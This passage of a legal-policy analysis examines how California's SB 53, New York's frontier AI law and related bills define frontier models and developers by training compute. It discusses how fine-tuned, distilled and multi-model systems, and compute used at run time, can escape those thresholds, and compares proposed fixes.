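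Industry groups used this kind of argument to criticize California's bills. The Chamber of Commerce coalition complained in 2024 that SB 1047 regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". In July 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, asked for thresholds based on a model's capabilities, operating setting and specific uses. In the same letter, it attacked SB 53 for a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the bill did not contain, but the proposal does not depend on that mistake.

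Regulating how AI is used works well when the user is a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but badly against someone planning a massacre, who is already breaking the law and won't comply with reporting rules. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the governor's approach would let companies develop dangerous systems and then forbid people to misuse them, with no way to enforce the ban. For the disasters these laws address, the developer is often the last party that can test a model and withhold it before a criminal gets it.

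That reply is much weaker for a combined system. If the danger appears only when several models work together, no developer can find it by testing its own model alone. The company that assembles the models can test them together, and it is usually an ordinary business that regulators can locate. A law could require that company to test the finished product without requiring anyone to monitor every customer's use of it.

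Deciding which assembled products to test is difficult. A shop's chatbot may combine a small model, a search tool and a router, and tens of thousands of businesses might sell something similar. A test based on what the product can do would be fairer than one based on the number of parts, but harder to apply. The short-lived performance test in SB 1047's April 2024 text raised the same problem even for single models, and the Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

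### Does computing at the time of use defeat the threshold?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that training thresholds become less useful as more of a system's ability comes from computing done while it is running. Venkat Somala, Anson Ho and Séb Krier have separately argued the same. LawAI shares this concern but accepted in April 2025 that lawmakers have to set some threshold, and concluded that any number they choose will eventually become obsolete.

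Suppose a model with 100 billion weights finds a particular kind of software flaw in 1 percent of its attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. If a company runs 300 independent attempts and uses a program to recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. At two operations per weight for each token, the attempts take 1.2×10^18 operations. These operations cost less than $2 at the earlier price and don't count as training.

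A larger model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs only 29 attempts to reach the same 95 percent. But if each attempt costs ten times as much, the total cost is almost the same. On this task, the smaller model is as useful to an attacker as the larger one, although only the larger one may be above the threshold.

The method has limits that favour the threshold's defenders. If the small model never succeeds, repeating the task a thousand times will not help. The attempts also may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to do so in the same way each time. And someone has to recognise the right answer. A program can quickly check whether an attack on a copy of a computer system worked, but checking a recipe for a biological weapon would require a laboratory and considerable skill.

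Developers of the largest models can also use more computation per question, so the biggest models will probably stay ahead on the hardest tasks. Training compute is still a reasonable guide to which models deserve attention first, but it poorly predicts the best performance a company can get from a model below the compute threshold. It should be least accurate for cyberattacks, where results are easy to check.

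### Will companies license or assemble models instead of training them?

Another prediction is that the companies with the most influence over how people use AI will rent frontier models, or build systems from models that anyone can download, rather than train frontier models themselves. The newsletter Out of Control expected most large American firms to rent them.

Leaving out systems built on rented models is easier to defend, because the laws still cover the developer of a rented frontier model. A company that wants the strongest possible product will normally include the strongest model it can get, so most powerful combined systems probably contain a model the laws already cover. But nobody has to assess the particular product, and the model's developer cannot foresee every combination.

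A system built entirely from smaller models has no such developer, and better training methods will make these systems stronger. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every year, a model as good as a 10^26-operation model from 2024 would take 2.5×10^25 operations to train in 2026, or about $35 million of computing at the earlier price. A system that routes queries among three of these models would still be outside the laws, even though each performs as well as a model that was above the threshold two years earlier.

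Supporters of SB 53 can answer that the frontier will have moved on by then and that the law is meant to watch the frontier. AGORA's copy supports this, since the legislature wrote that it wanted to alert the public to risks from the "very most advanced" systems. Anthropic also praised the bill in September 2025 for exempting smaller companies that were "less likely to develop powerful models". This argument is persuasive if a model's danger depends on its being ahead of others, as it might when attackers and defenders use the same tools. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because if a model could help a novice make one in 2024, an equally capable model can do so in 2026, even if it is far behind the frontier.

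### Should the threshold follow the company?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should target companies instead of models. Such a law would count all of a company's AI spending, however the company divided it, and could let a regulator examine everything the company was doing, including how its models worked together.

The California academics cautioned against customary measures of company size that ignore "the specifics of the AI industry". That warning applies less to this proposal than to SB 53's revenue test, because an airline with billions in revenue and a small AI budget would meet a revenue test but not a test of spending on AI. The main difficulty would be accounting, since a company that uses the same chips to run its search engine and to train models would have to divide the cost between them. Outsiders would find the result harder to verify than the compute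 for a single training run.

A company threshold would also miss the cheapest combined systems. Suppose a firm downloads three open-weight models and spends $5 million connecting them. It may end up with much the same product as a company that spent $250 million training its own, but its spending will be tiny by comparison. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore suits large developers that divide their training among several models, but does little about small firms that assemble systems from other people's work. Only a test of the finished system would cover those firms.

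### Have developers changed how they build?

No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that a developer kept a model below 10^26 operations, split up a training run or switched to a system of smaller models because of these laws. The Chamber of Progress warned in July 2025 that SB 53 could push AI development out of California, but the warning was about where companies would work, not how they would design their products.

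The lack of evidence is unsurprising because the laws are so new. Companies also combine small models for other reasons, such as saving money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. An outsider who saw a company do this could not tell whether legal advice had influenced the decision.

One possible sign that developers were deliberately staying below the threshold would be a cluster of models just under it, with many at 9×10^25 operations and few at 1.1×10^26. Economists look for the same pattern in tax returns when a higher rate begins at a certain income. They have the returns to work from, but many AI developers do not publish their training compute, and a company that stayed below the threshold to avoid attention would have little reason to start publishing it.

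Most companies probably have little incentive to avoid the laws. Existing frontier developers would keep that status even if their next products combined smaller models, and start-ups face no penalties under the main reporting provisions. The main exception is large companies that have never crossed the threshold, which could avoid having to publish safety frameworks and reports.

Even for them, the savings may be small compared with what they would give up. At the earlier price, SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation is less than 1 percent of the cost of a training run at the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill, printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that expected a larger model to be much better would be unwise to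 give it up just to avoid writing these documents. Stricter duties, such as SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, would have given companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

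## Who can change the definitions, and what changes have been proposed?

Only the California and New York legislatures can change the 10^26 threshold or the other definitions in their laws. New York's oversight office can make rules about how the definitions apply, a power that no California agency has. Most proposals for new definitions concern companies that fine-tune other people's models, and few would cover a system built from smaller models.

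### Why California needs a new bill

SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency change both of the bill's operation-count thresholds every year from 2027. A new board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to 10^24 operations, for example, but it could not have added distilled models or combined systems to the definitions, because it could change only the numbers.

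The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given a similar power to the Attorney General, who could have redefined "large developer" by regulation to keep up with the technology, according to a committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025). By September, according to the California Assembly, lawmakers had replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Attorney General, who can sue companies under the law, therefore does not decide which companies it covers.

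The new procedure is slower. If the department reports on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the new definition will take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. LawAI argued in April 2025 that officials should be able to update such definitions "quickly, regularly, and easily", but California's procedure meets only the second of these criteria.

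Curl wrote that the Department of Technology "can update this definition", which overstates its role. He also urged state officials to clear up ambiguities before enforcing the law. The Attorney General could clear up some of them by announcing when the office would sue a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The announcement would not bind courts, but companies would know what to expect.

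### What the Department of Technology may recommend

The review clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, sets a goal for each of three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers of those models "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

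The goal for "frontier developer" matters most to companies that modify existing models. A hotel chain that fine-tunes a frontier model for its booking service is not at the frontier, so the department would struggle to justify a definition that included it. The goal also lends some support to the view that the present definition counts only a company's own compute. But it could well include a company that spends $111 million further training a downloaded model and ends up with one of the best models in the world.

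The clause leaves out the definitions of "foundation model" and "artificial intelligence model", on which the argument for covering combined systems depends. The department could still recommend that "frontier model" include several models working as one product, though that would require a broad reading of an instruction about foundation models. The Legislature can change any definition, whatever the department recommends.

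The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form with a separate field for each of the three definitions, and reserved the right to publish responses with the senders' names. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's public log of agency reports, shows no filing so far.

### How the criteria apply to modified and combined models

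Counting the base model's compute does badly on the criteria that a measure should be simple, possible to determine early and verifiable by outsiders, because the original developer may never have published the figure.

That objection would be much weaker if developers had to publish their training compute. Neither state requires transparency reports to include it. Adding this one figure would let modifiers and outsiders calculate the total compute, at least for models whose developers comply with the law.

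Counting a teacher's compute is even harder. A student model may learn from several teachers, and someone who downloads it usually can't tell from the weights which models generated its training text. The definition would also have to specify how much of that text must come from a teacher before the teacher's compute counts. Otherwise, a developer that used a frontier model to generate 1 percent of its training data might have to add all 2×10^26 operations used to train that frontier model.

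A rule that added up the training compute of every model in a combined system would be easier to apply to a company that trained the models itself. If a company trains three models for one assistant, it knows how much compute it used for each, so the rule would be almost as easy to apply as the present one. But if it rents the models from three suppliers, it would have to ask each for its figures, and its legal status could change after launch if a supplier replaced a model. Outsiders often cannot tell how many models an assistant uses.

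The criteria therefore favour counting what a company did itself, but they don't rule out a broader count. The statute calls for earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible". It also requires the department to consider whether the definitions still reflect technological developments, and distillation is one of them.

The department "shall align" its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow, but it only has to take international thresholds into account. Congress has not adopted a definition, and the draft Great American AI Act would use California's threshold, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. If that draft became law and left the state laws in place, alignment would probably change little.

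### What New York's office can do by rule

Section 1429 of New York's act (New York Legislature, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, but the section does not mention the definitions. Under ordinary administrative law, an agency can settle what unclear words in a statute mean but cannot contradict clear ones.

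The office could therefore explain who "the developer" is in the rule for counting compute. It could also decide whether the customer or the host has "used" the computing power when a customer fine-tunes a model on the host's machines. It could not lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, and it would probably lose in court if it tried to restore the distillation clause that the legislature repealed, or treated three separately trained models behind a router as one model.

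Section 1429 also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which may be more useful here. The office could require frontier developers to publish their training compute or describe how they tested a model together with tools and other models. The public would then learn more about modified and combined products without any change in the definitions. The section does not specify who would have to report, but the act's main duties fall on frontier developers, so a start-up that only rents models could reasonably challenge a rule requiring it to report.

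From 2028 the office must also produce a yearly report containing any "recommended updates to this article". The New York State Legislature's wording covers the whole act, so the office could propose a new category for distilled models or combined systems, which would be awkward for California's department. The office can also accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's, but only for incident reporting, so it could not use this power to adopt a federal definition of a frontier model. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have proposed any rule on the definitions.

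### Three proposals applied to one base model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. A hotel chain spends $139,000 fine-tuning it to handle bookings. A company whose whole business is an AI coding assistant adapts the same model, spending either the same amount as the hotel chain or $111 million, which buys 8×10^25 operations of training. The table shows whether each company would be a frontier developer.

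| Rule | Hotel chain, $139,000 | Coding company, $139,000 | Coding company, $111 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present definition, counting only a company's own compute | No | No | No |
| Curl's proposal: count the base model's compute, but only for companies with a substantial AI business | No | Yes | Yes |
| Count anyone who adds more than a third of the original compute | No | No | Yes |
| Present definition, plus a statement that outsiders' changes create no duties for the original developer | No | No | No |

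Curl's proposal fits the statutory goal for "frontier developer" fairly well. He wanted a definition that would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb, and he acknowledged that "substantial AI development business" would be ambiguous. A test based on the share of revenue from AI could leave out Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. A test based on absolute spending would work better and bring the rule close to the company-based approach in the Carnegie Endowment essay.

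Another option is to count staff. A proposed ballot measure on the California Attorney General's website defines a "Frontier AI Company" partly by its research operations in California. A company can meet that part of the definition by having 100 people there who work mainly on frontier AI "research, development, safety, or deployment". For Curl's purpose, a drafter should leave out deployment, because a large hotel chain could easily have 100 people putting AI into its booking software.

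The coding company would be a frontier developer under Curl's proposal even if it had barely changed the model. This would close the loophole he was worried about, but could lead to many reports on nearly identical models. The company would still need to find out the base model's compute. Limiting the rule to AI businesses would reduce the number of companies with that problem, but the companies still covered would have it.

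The one-third rule comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Under them, a modifier generally takes on a provider's obligations if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example, the threshold is 6.7×10^25 operations, or about $93 million. SB 1047's June 2024 text used a similar test with a 25 percent threshold.

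Under the guidelines, a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this would be 3.3×10^25, almost the same as the fixed number in the final version of SB 1047.

A one-third rule would close part of the gap that leaves some frontier models without a frontier developer. If one company trains a base model with 3×10^25 operations and another adds 8×10^25, the second company would be responsible for the result because it added far more than a third of the original compute. But if the base model took 9.9×10^25 operations and the modifier added 2×10^24, the modifier would be well below one third and the finished model would still have no frontier developer. Two successive modifiers could also each add 30 percent without either reaching one third.

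California and New York would need to add a one-third rule to the present definition rather than replace the definition with it. If a base model took more than 3×10^26 operations to train, a third of its compute is more than 10^26. A company that used 1.1×10^26 operations to modify a model trained with 10^27 is a frontier developer today, but it would not be one if the one-third rule were the only test.

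The newsletter Out of Control and three trade groups proposed, in different forms, to protect original developers. The proposal would not impose a duty on any of the modifiers. A narrow version would confirm what is already the natural reading, that a developer need not publish a transparency report on a version somebody else releases. A broad version could do harm, because if outsiders' changes never created any duty, a developer might argue that its risk assessment could ignore the removal of safeguards.

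A legislature could combine the narrow statement with a one-third rule. The original developer would know when it was no longer responsible for new versions, and a company that had done a large amount of further training would become responsible for them.

### Illinois, Michigan and Congress

Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, uses the same definition of a frontier model as California, according to Maldonado. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the main difference is that Illinois requires outside evaluation, while large developers in California and New York only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Neither account describes a separate rule for modified or combined models. The dispute about inherited compute could therefore arise in Illinois too, where a company that lost might have to pay for an evaluation as well as publish documents.

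According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would instead cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. If money spent adapting someone else's model counts, the bill would cover the coding company after its $111 million of training, but not the hotel chain.

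The Michigan bill could also cover a company that trains three models at $83 million each and puts them behind a router. Training two of them within a year would take the company's spending past $100 million, even though no model came near 10^26 operations. The bill would still not cover a firm that connected three free models for $5 million. CSIS described the bill as far from final approval.

The Reason Foundation warned that compliance would become harder if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions. That is a fair objection to fixing these problems one state at a time. If New York adopted a one-third rule and California did not, the same training run would make the coding company a frontier developer in one state but not the other.

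Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would cover a distilled model that performed as well as its teacher, however little it cost to train. It could cover combined systems only if the evaluators tested the finished product. The hotel chain's version would probably still count as a frontier model, because light fine-tuning leaves most abilities in place. Congress would therefore also have to decide whether the chain or the original developer was responsible for it.

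The definition would also change as frontier models advance, because Maldonado wants to keep the category small. A distilled model could therefore fall outside it without becoming any less capable.

### California's November recommendations

California may widen its rules before it settles any of these questions. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, separate from the Department of Technology's review. The recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised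 to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The announcement refers to "all AI developers" without defining the term. A bill that used it in its everyday sense might cover the coding company, the hotel chain and a start-up that puts a router in front of three small models, but a bill that kept SB 53's definition of a frontier developer would probably cover none of them. The bill's drafters will have to decide whether fine-tuning a model, or connecting several, makes someone a developer.

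Testing at deployment could catch dangers that appear only when models and tools work together, if the tester examines the whole product. A shutdown order would be less effective against modified copies of a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Spangler reported that Governor Hochul said in September that New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", so the state may face the same difficulty.

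California's 2026 session produced two laws on outside assessment. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor of California describes both as concerning assessments of "AI systems and models", so an assessor could examine a router and its three models as a single product. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists both laws in its key takeaways, but no change to SB 53's definitions. A company that assembles such a product could choose to have it assessed, but SB 53 still would not require it to.
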